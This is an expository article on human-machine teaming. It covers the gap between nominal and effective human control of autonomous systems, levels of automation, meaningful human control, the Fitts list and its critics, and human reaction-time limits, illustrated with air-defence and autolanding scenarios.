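# Human-machine teaming and the control people actually have over autonomous systems

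## What does it take for a person to control a machine that acts on its own?

Human-machine teaming is people and automated systems working together on a task, and the field that studies this. The machines sense their surroundings, choose an action and carry it out without step-by-step instructions. They include autopilots, driver-assistance systems, plant controllers, air-defence batteries and, more recently, software agents. A person usually remains in charge of them. The field grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and now includes law and moral philosophy. Much of the research examines how far the person in charge can change what the machine does.

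In a hypothetical case, an operator is monitoring a ship's air-defence system when the radar picks up a fast object. The software classifies it as a hostile missile, and the launcher will fire in three seconds unless she presses an abort button. She has complete authority over the launch. But the object is a friendly aircraft whose transponder, the radio that identifies it, has failed. To save the aircraft, she must notice the alert, find evidence that the classification is wrong, conclude that it is wrong and press the button. If that evidence is on a second screen that takes four seconds to call up, the launcher will fire before she can see it, so she can save the aircraft only by luck.

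The operator has nominal control, which is the authority to direct or stop a machine, whether or not she could use it in time and with good reason. She lacks effective control, which is the ability to change what the machine does, in the intended direction, before the outcome is final. The direction matters because an operator who aborted every launch would spare the friendly aircraft but also let every real missile through. Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, call nominal control an "illusion of human control" in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. They warn of people whom an organisation includes mainly to satisfy policy, or who serve as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

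### What effective control requires

To control the machine, a person must perceive the relevant facts, understand what they mean, judge correctly what to do, have time for all of this, and have a means of acting that works. Any of these can fail while the operator's authority remains unchanged. The alert may appear on a screen she is not watching. She may see a red symbol without knowing that the software gives red to anything with a silent transponder. She may understand the situation and still judge badly, holding fire on a missile because last week's alarm was false. She may have only three seconds to respond, which may be too few. The button may do nothing, because a wire has broken or because the launcher stops accepting commands in the last second of the countdown.

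*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar list from psychology, law and philosophy. It says an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The paper calls a stop button that doesn't work a "pseudo-option". Having only a few seconds to answer a warning can leave a person without the knowledge she needs, and an override available for only a split second can also take away her causal power. Self-control includes attention, so a job watching self-driving vehicles fails this requirement if it is dull enough to make any normal person's mind wander, even if every button works. An overseer who could stop the machine but doesn't care to fails the requirement of fitting intentions.

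A NATO team, whose work Boardman and McNeish describe, divided human control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree: freedom of choice, ability to affect the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what the system will do. Separating understanding of the situation from understanding of the system is useful because an operator can know exactly what is in the sky without knowing how the system will classify it.

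Researchers disagree somewhat over how much thought control requires. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot would injure a worker. They count this as real oversight, though they concede that it could be called a jolt rather than a decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead give reflexively pushing a button when a light goes on as an example of human presence that falls short of control. Both verdicts seem right, because the two people have seen different things. The person in the factory sees the danger directly, and stopping the arm is almost always safe. A light on an air-defence console is the machine's own output, and stopping may be fatal. How much time a person needs therefore depends on how much she has to find out and whether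 any action is safe by default.

People seem to sense whether they have a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without one felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone's crash, than overseers who had one. These feelings are only indirect evidence of what the overseers could have done.

Human factors researchers call much of this perceiving and understanding "situation awareness". Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Its three levels are perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, comprehending their meaning, and projecting what will happen next. For example, an operator perceives a track on the radar, comprehends that it is an aircraft coming in to land, and projects that it will turn away within seconds.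 Endsley identifies attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness. Projection matters most when the machine is fast, because an operator who knows only the present situation is already late. An operator who is aware of the situation can still make a bad decision, so judgement is a separate condition for control.

### Supervisory control and the language of loops

The operator at the console supervises the interceptor and the radar instead of steering them by hand. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when necessary. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied the idea for remotely operated vehicles and mechanical arms on the sea floor. The machine handles the well-defined subtasks, while the human supervisor handles the unpredictable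 parts and communicates with the machine only occasionally.

Writers on policy usually describe such arrangements by a person's relation to a "loop". A person is "in the loop" if the machine waits for her input before it acts, and "on the loop" if it acts unless she intervenes. Boardman and McNeish treat the second arrangement as another name for supervisory control. In debates about weapons, "out of the loop" means that a machine acts with nobody placed to intervene. In human factors, it means that a person no longer follows what an automated system is doing and so is slow or wrong when needed. Someone whose job is to be on the loop can be out of it in this second sense.

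None of these phrases covers the second screen, the three seconds or the broken wire. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace part of the trouble to a confusion between two kinds of loop. In Sheridan's diagrams of remote control, the person is part of a real loop, in which information flows from sensors to the person and commands flow back to the motors. A colleague kept "in the loop" receives information, but nobody expects her to act. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue that decision systems, such as software that screens job applicants, lack the return path in Sheridan's diagrams, so the metaphor implies control that does not exist.

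They call the result "humanwashing", after "greenwashing", because the label makes a system look safe without disclosing what the human does. The law can reward this, since Wilson and colleagues read the EU's data protection regulation as applying its safeguards on automated decisions only to those based "solely on automated processing". Including a human somewhere in the process can therefore exempt a system from those safeguards. They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones.

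The evidence supports only part of the charge. Matching the better of the two on average is a demanding standard, and a person employed to catch a rare disaster might fail it and still be worth having. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators did catch automated errors. Wilson and colleagues don't count how often the label is empty, but propose surveys and workplace observation to find out. They do establish that the label proves nothing by itself. A reader who meets it still needs to know what effect the human has on the decision, and what evidence there is of that effect.

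### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank offered something more exact than a loop, a scale of ten levels for dividing a decision between person and computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it. In outline:

1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
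3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only on request.
9. It acts, and reports only if it selects the event for reporting.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

If a distracted operator does nothing, a machine at level 5 does not act, but a machine at level 6 does. The air-defence system belongs at level 6, though how well it fits depends on which version of the wording is used. In the 1978 version, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop it, while the 2000 version mentions only a restricted time. Three seconds fits the 2000 wording but probably not the 1978 wording.

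A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. So Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four stages, and designers can automate each to a different level.

| Stage | What it covers | The air-defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensing and registering data | The radar finds and follows objects unaided |
| Information analysis | Combining data, inferring, predicting | Software labels the object hostile; the evidence is on a second screen |
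| Decision selection | Choosing an action | Software chooses to fire; the operator has three seconds to veto |
| Action implementation | Carrying the action out | The launcher fires by itself |

Suppose engineers kept the veto but gave the analysis back to the operator, showing speed, heading and transponder signal on her main screen with no label. The system's rating on the ten-level scale would stay the same, but she would have her own evidence instead of a verdict to check, and more work to do in the same three seconds. The four stages show that trade-off. They also allow a fuller definition of "degree of automation" as how much of the sensing, analysis, decision and action a machine performs, and how independently.

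Both schemes describe a division of labour but do not settle whether it is a good one, the question behind Fitts's list, the 1951 comparison of what people and machines do best. The schemes also may not predict how operators behave. In reply to a commentary by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what people do in complex working systems, and that research should move out of constrained, artificial tasks.

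### Teammates or tools

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines teaming as a partnership in which people and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication, and calls for machines to be "effective teammates rather than mere tools". According to Chiou and Lee's *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, research on supervisory control treats the operator as a processor of information who needs the right facts at the right moment. Chiou and Lee would instead study the person and machine as a pair, and ask whether the machine is responsive, meaning that it anticipates what its partner needs and adapts to it. A responsive air-defence system might detect that the operator had not opened the second screen, which holds the transponder data, and show the data on the first. Chiou and Lee had drawn up criteria for responsiveness when they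 wrote, but had not yet tested them on people.

Many researchers object that machines are not teammates. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vocabulary of teams but gives good grounds for the objection. Shared norms and accountability restrain a human colleague, who can be asked to explain herself and can lose her job. AI agents lack these restraints, and a software update can change how an agent behaves from one session to the next. A person and an agent may therefore share an understanding of the task even though the person has lost oversight of it. Good coordination with a machine is still worth designing for, but the word "teammate" invites people to infer from it that someone can stop the machine. The argument against that inference is theoretical and has no experiment behind it, but it is enough reason to reject the inference.

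### Control with nobody at the controls

So far control has meant a person intervening. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead base their account on the philosophy of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first requirement, because he recognises the reason to go out but cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account to machines by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. They propose two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, where its use in treaty language is still disputed.

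The first condition, tracking, requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. It must also do so in situations that did not occur, so a good record is not enough. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies well, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. An air-defence system that fires at aircraft with silent transponders has the same defect, since it will perform well only until a friendly aircraft's transponder fails.

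Tracing, the other condition, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who can understand both its capabilities and effects and that others may rightly hold her responsible for them. If the programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do, the condition isn't met because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

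A machine can meet the tracking condition with nobody at the controls, because the reasons it responds to may be those of designers or legislators. A driverless car, for example, obeys traffic law whatever its passenger would prefer. Changing the surroundings can also help. A car that cannot cope with cyclists may stay under meaningful control if cars and cyclists have separate lanes. The account's proponents accept the uncomfortable consequence that a machine can be under meaningful control and still be used wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what she wants and she is clearly responsible for the attack.

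Critics have found the idea of tracking reasons hard to apply. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that reasons may not favour any single action even after they are weighed, which leaves it unclear what a system that tracks them should do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can track a person's immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track more distant ones. For example, a software agent might carry out each instruction correctly and still defeat the purpose of the project.

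Chiou and Lee point out that tracking and tracing do not fully deal with problems that arise in the moment. This matters at the console, because the air-defence system could satisfy both conditions through its designers and commanders while the operator had control in name only. That may be the best arrangement available. Boardman and McNeish note that live supervision is sometimes impossible because an enemy has cut communications, the response must be too fast, or there are more machines than people can watch. People can then exercise control beforehand by limiting where, when and against what the system may act. This gives them hours or months to decide instead of three seconds, but they must foresee problems such as the friendly aircraft with the broken transponder.

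## What are people and machines each better at, and should that decide who does what?

Designers settle much of an operator's control beforehand, when they choose which tasks to give to people and which to machines. Human factors researchers call this choice function allocation. The best-known rule, to give each task to whichever does it better, comes from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) set out a research programme for the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the country's future control system. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and wrote it with nine other psychologists.

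To plan the research, they needed some idea of what controllers and pilots would do in that future system. They saw four possibilities: full automation, automation with a person monitoring it, machines doing most of the work while people performed certain critical functions, and people in charge with better displays and computers to help them. To guide the choice, they listed eleven abilities, six in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines seemed to surpass people.

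### Machines as monitors

Fitts and colleagues strongly opposed automation with a person watching, because people with little to do grow bored and inattentive. A controller who must take over in an emergency also needs to know the current traffic picture and what happened shortly before, which means following the traffic all along. They therefore proposed that "in general machines should monitor humans". Railways already worked this way, with people moving the trains along and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. In air traffic control, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

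Under this advice, the operator at the air-defence console would choose the targets and fire, while the software would block any launch into a restricted area such as a civil air corridor. She would stay busy and informed, and the software would enforce a simple rule. The drawback is speed. A navy automates the launch because it expects missiles to arrive faster than an operator can deal with them.

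The psychologists offered their view of human monitors as a hypothesis and suggested testing it in power plants and military lookout posts. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected some readers to dispute it.

### The list at the end of 2026

| Better in 1951 | Ability | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting small amounts of light or sound | No; instruments register far fainter signals |
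| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Not as a general rule; unfamiliar conditions still cause machine errors |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | On average yes, by a shrinking margin |
| People | Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | No for storage; people have lost their clear lead in recall |
| People | Reasoning inductively | Not as a general rule; machine learning is induction from data |
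| People | Exercising judgement | Depends on the field, and on what counts as judgement |
| Machines | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Yes |
| Machines | Doing repetitive, routine tasks | Yes |
| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Yes |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | Yes |
| Machines | Doing many things at once | Yes |

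All the entries in the machines' favour on the Fitts list still hold, but most of those in people's favour have failed or weakened. Fitts and colleagues had allowed for this by comparing people only with "present-day machines". Their example of human perception was a driver easily recognising her own car when it is dirty and seen from an odd angle. Sixty years later, de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, named face recognition and lip-reading among the tasks at which computers beat people under certain conditions.

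In the 1951 account, judgement means using similar past cases to deal with one that matches none of them exactly. Diagnosing a difficult illness is a reasonable test of it. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study doesn't measure how well either would examine or treat a real patient, or how well a physician would supervise the system.

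Improvisation is harder to score. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a share of the test's projects, not of jobs in the economy. Because the index covers finished remote work, it is weak evidence of how well agents would run a plant or fly an aircraft, or of whether a client could have corrected the agent halfway through.

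Professionals still do better on most of these projects, but their lead shrank greatly in thirteen months. A control room may stay in service for decades, so a division of work based on current averages could become outdated while the room is still in use. The designer also needs to know which cases the machine will get wrong. Averages don't identify those cases, and nobody labels them in advance.

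### The case against choosing by comparison

In a 1963 article that de Winter and Dodou quote, Jordan accepted every fact in the list but objected to its use. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe the task in terms that fit both, such as speed or force. With a description that exact, an engineer can probably build a machine to do the task, so repeated comparison tends to "design the man out of the system". Jordan saw people as flexible but inconsistent and machines as consistent but inflexible, which is a reason to combine them instead of ranking them. Fitts had noticed the same paradox a year earlier, and by then he considered his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

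De Winter and Dodou answer that the list avoids the paradox because it includes human abilities that nobody can describe mechanically. Their main example is the 1951 statement that no one had succeeded in building a machine that reasons inductively. They concede elsewhere in the paper that machine learning has since enabled computers to reason inductively, so their answer is weak.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the work that automation leaves to people, mainly in process plants where computers had taken over much of the normal running. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, and operators get the tasks that the designers could not think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection rather than ones chosen because people do them well, and they usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

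Taking over from the computer is harder than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong, and the operator has had little recent practice. Monitoring requires her to check the decisions of a computer that the owners installed because it makes better or faster decisions than she does. She cannot repeat its work in the time available, so she can only consider whether the result seems acceptable, using the same judgement that the owners thought inadequate. Hiring a lower-paid, unskilled monitor would not solve this, because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains, such a person would not know what to look for.

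Microsoft's figures for the very hard cases show roughly how large this problem is. Suppose a physician who is right 36% of the time checks a system that is right 83% of the time, and their errors are independent. She would be right and the system wrong in about 6% of cases (0.36 × 0.17), while the system would be right and she would be wrong in about 53% (0.83 × 0.64). If she overruled the system whenever they disagreed, she would replace nearly nine correct diagnoses with wrong ones for each error she corrected. A real physician might do better, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one, but she would need some evidence beyond her own first opinion.

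Operators may also resent what remains of the job. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators turned off the automatic control at night unless managers stayed on site. She suggests that skill gives operators status and the knowledge that they could take over if they had to. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely need anyone to intervene.

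Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, extended the criticism to the whole method. (MABA-MABA is an old abbreviation for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Assigning tasks by comparing people with machines assumes that a designer can give one of a person's tasks to a machine and leave the rest of the job unchanged. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would instead ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

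A machine that does its own task very well can still make people's work harder. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes autonomous mining trucks that repeat their routes so exactly that they wear ruts in the road, which human drivers then have trouble with. Engineers had to program some variation into the trucks' paths.

Fitts and colleagues had found a similar effect in air traffic control centres. The placement of new flight-progress boards kept assistants from seeing what controllers were doing. Assistants could no longer help with much of the work or learn the job by watching, so the authorities thought they might have to set up special schools. Comparing the old and new boards only as displays would not have revealed this problem.

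A strength can become a fault when people and machines work together. Lists of what each does better often credit people with "graceful degradation", meaning their performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. Bainbridge advises against building this into machines and wants automatic systems to fail obviously. An automatic controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault also hides it, so the operator may see nothing unusual until the process is beyond control.

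### Why the list survives

Despite this criticism, a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the list, or a variant of it, was still the most widely used method of function allocation. De Winter and Dodou explain its popularity by treating it as a scientific theory meant to predict how designers allocate tasks. They judge it by six criteria: plausible assumptions, consistency with what is known, intelligibility, simplicity, fit with the data, and application to new cases. They think it does well on all six. It is easy to understand, and it correctly predicts that designers will automate routine tasks and leave diagnosis and planning to people. More elaborate methods often apply only to a narrow problem or a laboratory.

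They also make the practical complaint that the critics' advice to make people and machines complementary doesn't tell an engineer whether to automate a particular function, and that it is hard to imagine a result that would prove the advice wrong. This is a fair point against Dekker and Woods, because somebody must still decide whether a person or a machine has control.

But the list can predict what designers do without showing that they do it well. Cummings observes that traditional engineers learn to remove variability from a system, which is why lists of human weaknesses appeal to them. If so, the list may predict designs accurately because it reflects the designers' habits. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that it also leaves out motivation, fatigue, cost and changes over time. They are more persuasive when they defend the rest of the 1951 report, which predicted the loss of manual skill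 and the difficulty of taking over from a machine decades before these became standard criticisms of automation.

*Function Allocation*, a 2025 review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the list as one of the field's earliest methods, but says designers should first ask whether complete automation is mandatory, for safety reasons for example, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, they have to divide the work between people and machines.

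### Later lists, and designing for mutual help

Some later versions keep the comparison but add conditions. Cummings sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they need. Skill-based tasks need practised responses, such as keeping an aircraft level. Rule-based tasks involve choosing and following a procedure, and knowledge-based tasks involve planning from an understanding of how things work. She adds a fourth category, expertise, which people acquire by using their knowledge under very different conditions. Computers do best at skill-based tasks, provided their sensors are reliable and uncertainty is low. The case for using a person grows as uncertainty rises.

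Her example is the airliner that lost engine power and came down in the Hudson River in 2009. The captain decided to ditch rather than try for a nearby airport, while the flight computers trimmed the aircraft and calculated the ideal gliding speed, which is difficult for a pilot to maintain. Asking whether the captain or the computers were better at flying would not have produced this division of work.

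Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, rewrote the list to show this kind of dependence. They thought the original focused too much on human shortcomings and so encouraged designers to patch them. Their "un-Fitts list" describes how machines can extend people's adaptability and grasp of context, and how people keep machines aligned with the real world. It describes joint work better, but it doesn't settle the engineer's practical question of who should do what.

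The division of work can also change from minute to minute. In a 1979 study that Bainbridge reviews, Chu and Rouse had a computer take over decisions when tasks began to queue. It took over when one task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, and when three were waiting if an autopilot was in control. Such a scheme relieves a busy operator, but she has to know which tasks the computer has taken, or both may leave the same task undone.

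Coactive design, which Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, offers a procedure for finding where people and machines need each other. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) describe it and apply their own version in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*. The designer breaks the work into functions, then rates every team member, human or machine, on each function, both as a performer and as a supporter of another member's performance. A performer may be able to do the whole function reliably, do it with less than full reliability, do part of it with help, or be unable to do it. A supporter's help may improve efficiency, improve reliability, be essential, or be impossible. The supporter rating, which Fitts's list lacks, is the analysis of interdependence.

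Baber and colleagues rated four software agents exploring a simulated maze on a scale from 3 down to 0. One agent, the collector, scored 3 for gathering tokens, and the other three scored 0. All four scored 0 for supporting that function, so none of them could help if the collector had trouble. A simple comparison of who gathers tokens best would have given the collector the job without revealing this problem. The researchers based the scores on their own assumptions, so the exercise demonstrates the method but doesn't show that it produces safer systems.

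### A test at the workbench

Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, tested allocation by comparison on 26 people sharing a tool with a robot arm. The task imitated blending, in which a worker grinds damage off a surface such as a fan blade. A screen under a clear cover showed the damage as dark patches. Removing a patch meant holding the tool over it and pressing down. Pressing harder removed the damage faster, up to a limit, but pressing where no damage remained created new damage, which the researchers called overblending.

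They split the work into positioning the tool and applying force, which gave four allocations, and every participant tried all four.

| Position | Force | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The baseline; high physical demand |
| Person | Robot | Highest acceptance; less physical demand than the baseline |
| Robot | Person | More overblending than when the roles were reversed; most frustration |
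| Robot | Robot, with the person watching for errors | Fastest; least overblending; second in acceptance; participants felt least useful |

Following Fitts, Mol and colleagues expected people to be better at positioning and the robot at pressing. That arrangement led to less overblending, frustration and physical demand than the reverse, although the two took about equally long. Participants also felt much less autonomy when they gave up control of position than when they gave up control of force, presumably because position determines where the work happens. The researchers conclude that their findings support Fitts's principles for physical collaboration.

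The results support a narrower claim. Neither way of sharing the task was faster than a person working alone, and neither reduced overblending. The robot did best when it had both functions, so a designer who considered only performance would have given it both and left the person to watch. Because the robot followed a planned path over the damage, the experiment didn't test whether people are better at finding damage and deciding where to grind, which is the list's basis for assigning positioning to them. The sessions were short, 22 of the participants were men, and the questionnaire about autonomy was new. It measured how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had.

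### Landing an aircraft

If each task goes to whoever does it better, the machine gets most of a landing. According to Cummings, military and commercial aircraft have been landing themselves for years, more precisely and smoothly than pilots do. A landing requires exact control of many changing quantities, and the computer controls them equally well when a pilot would be tired or unable to see clearly. The autopilot therefore follows the path to the runway, controls the speed and raises the nose before touchdown. The pilot watches, decides whether to land or go around (break off and climb away), and takes over if something fails.

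Suppose an aircraft on autopilot is descending through fog along a radio beam that marks the runway's centre line, and a truck parked near the transmitter has bent the beam to the left. The autopilot follows the bent beam. The pilot's main instrument relies on the same beam, so its needle stays in the middle. He can disconnect the autopilot, but he has no reason to. The aircraft is descending at 3.5 metres a second, so if the runway lights first appear at 30 metres above the ground, off to one side, he has less than nine seconds to recognise the error and climb away. Until the lights appear, his control is only nominal, however carefully he watches. If he takes over to land by hand, he may also be out of practice, a danger that Fitts and colleagues foresaw for pilots who routinely use automatic landing equipment.

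An analysis of interdependence starts from the same division of tasks and asks how the pilot and the computer could help each other.

| Task | Comparison gives it to | Possible help from the other | What the pilot gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the path | Autopilot | The pilot compares the beam with a satellite position on the same display | Evidence of a bent beam before the lights appear |
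| Touching down | Autopilot | The pilot lands by hand in good weather | Recent practice |
| Deciding whether to go around | Pilot | The computer warns him when the two positions disagree | More time to decide |
| Climbing away | Autopilot | The pilot gives the command with a single button | A quick means of acting on his decision |

The autopilot still lands the aircraft, but the pilot now has a chance to notice that it is landing in the wrong place. A designer could go further and follow the 1951 advice, with the pilot flying and the machine checking him. Fitts and colleagues described two aids that already kept the pilot at the controls. In one, a radar operator on the ground watched the approach and told him which heading and rate of descent to fly. In the other, an instrument on board worked out the bank and pitch changes he should make. The pilot would stay in practice and know the state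 of the aircraft throughout, but the landing would be less precise. The satellite cross-check also has a drawback. The two positions will sometimes disagree when the beam is correct, and the pilot will then abandon a landing that would have been safe.

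## How fast can a person perceive, decide and act compared with a machine?

The pilot who comes out of the fog beside the runway has less than nine seconds to see the error, decide and climb away. In a laboratory, people respond to a simple signal in about a quarter of a second. Outside the laboratory they take longer, because they also have to work out what the signal is and how to respond.

### The parts of a response

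*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) timed 1,469 New Zealand adults as they pressed a button whenever a large bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They knew that one would appear every second or two, and they had only one possible response. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 without the monitor and mouse delays. The researchers estimated from a separate finger-tapping test that detecting the target took about 131 milliseconds, which leaves 80 to 100 for the movement. Forty years of age added only about 22 milliseconds, mostly to the movement. *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* found a roughly similar division using electrical recordings. The visual part of the brain responded about 110 milliseconds after a picture changed, and the key press came at about 265.

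Identifying a signal and choosing a response take extra time. *The Reality of Myoelectric Prostheses* reports tests of an artificial hand controlled by the wearer's muscles. Reactions took 45 to 100 milliseconds longer when the signal determined which movement to make than when there was only one possible movement. The hand also added a delay. Even with only one possible movement, reactions took 270 to 290 milliseconds, compared with about 190 for a young adult's natural hand.

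The time for a choice grows in a regular way with the number of alternatives. The psychologist W. E. Hick varied that number in a 1952 experiment, which *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes, and Hyman extended the work a year later. The result is the Hick-Hyman law:

RT = a + b log₂(n)

Here RT is the average reaction time, n is the number of equally likely alternatives, and a is the time for everything except identifying and choosing. The logarithm gives the uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely alternatives, and b is the time per bit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits a second, so b is about 0.2 seconds.

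Suppose an operator has eight equally likely alarms, each with its own button under one of her fingers, and that a is 0.2 seconds and each bit adds another 0.2 seconds. Eight alternatives make three bits, so she takes 0.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8 seconds to respond. Sixteen alarms would make four bits, and she would take one second.

If the buttons are across the panel, she must also reach for them. Paul Fitts, the editor of the 1951 report, also measured the difficulty of a reach in bits, as log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Reaching for a button 2 centimetres wide and 32 centimetres away has a difficulty of five bits. People manage 10 to 12 bits a second in such tasks, so the reach takes about half a second and the whole response about 1.3 seconds. That is nearly half of the three seconds the operator at the air-defence console has, and it includes no time for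 considering whether the software is right.

When some alarms are more common than others, the law uses the average uncertainty instead of log₂(n). If one of the eight alarms accounts for 90% of occurrences, the average uncertainty falls from 3 bits to about 0.75, and the predicted average time falls to 0.35 seconds. Most of that improvement comes from the common alarm, which the operator expects. She will respond more slowly to the rare alarms, which may be the ones she was hired to handle.

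The constant b depends heavily on the task. The time a person takes to start an eye movement doesn't grow with the number of alternatives (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005, *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection*). Pointing a joystick at a target slows only slightly as the possible locations increase from two to eight (Berryhill, Kveraga and Hughes, *Effects of directional uncertainty on visually-guided joystick pointing*). A designer can therefore shorten response times by placing the control where the signal appears. It is harder to tell how much of the saving comes from identifying the signal and how much from choosing the response, because Hick and Hyman varied both kinds of uncertainty together. *The roles of stimulus and response uncertainty in forced-choice performance* (2016) set out to separate them.

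### When another signal follows

A person who is still choosing a response to one signal responds late to the next. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* sets out the usual explanation, which is that people can perceive and move mostly in parallel but can select only one response at a time.

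In *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*, van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues (2013) measured how responding to one event can delay the response to the next. Thirteen people used a joystick to keep a dot level with a target that jumped without warning. When the joystick set the dot's position, responding to one jump interfered with responding to the next if the jumps were less than 250 milliseconds apart. This threshold rose to 350 milliseconds when the joystick set the dot's velocity, and to 550 when it set the acceleration, as a thruster does for a spacecraft. On the simplest account, the extra delay is the threshold minus the time between jumps. A person controlling acceleration would then respond 450 milliseconds later than usual to a jump that came 100 milliseconds after the previous one.

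When people controlled velocity or acceleration, the interference appeared only if the target reversed direction, which suggests that continuing a movement causes less interference than reversing it. Earlier experiments had found a similar delay when one signal was a light and the other a sound, and when one response was spoken and the other manual. Replacing a warning light with a voice therefore doesn't let an operator respond to two alarms at once.

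### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimated from measurements of many tasks that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. For example, a very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter by saying that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and 1,000 is roughly 2 to the power of 10.

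The limit holds even when a person is only taking in information, so slow fingers don't explain it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube, cover their eyes and then solve it. One record holder took in the arrangement, about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses collect about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times what a person's behaviour uses.

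The estimate covers only differences that affect the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't, because the text stays the same. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that this leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He accepted the figure for conscious tasks but said that including these signals would make the rate "vastly higher".

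Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second. The company assumes that each of 14 groups of joints can be in any of ten positions, updated ten times a second. This overestimates the information because it treats each group's position as independent of the other groups and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier.

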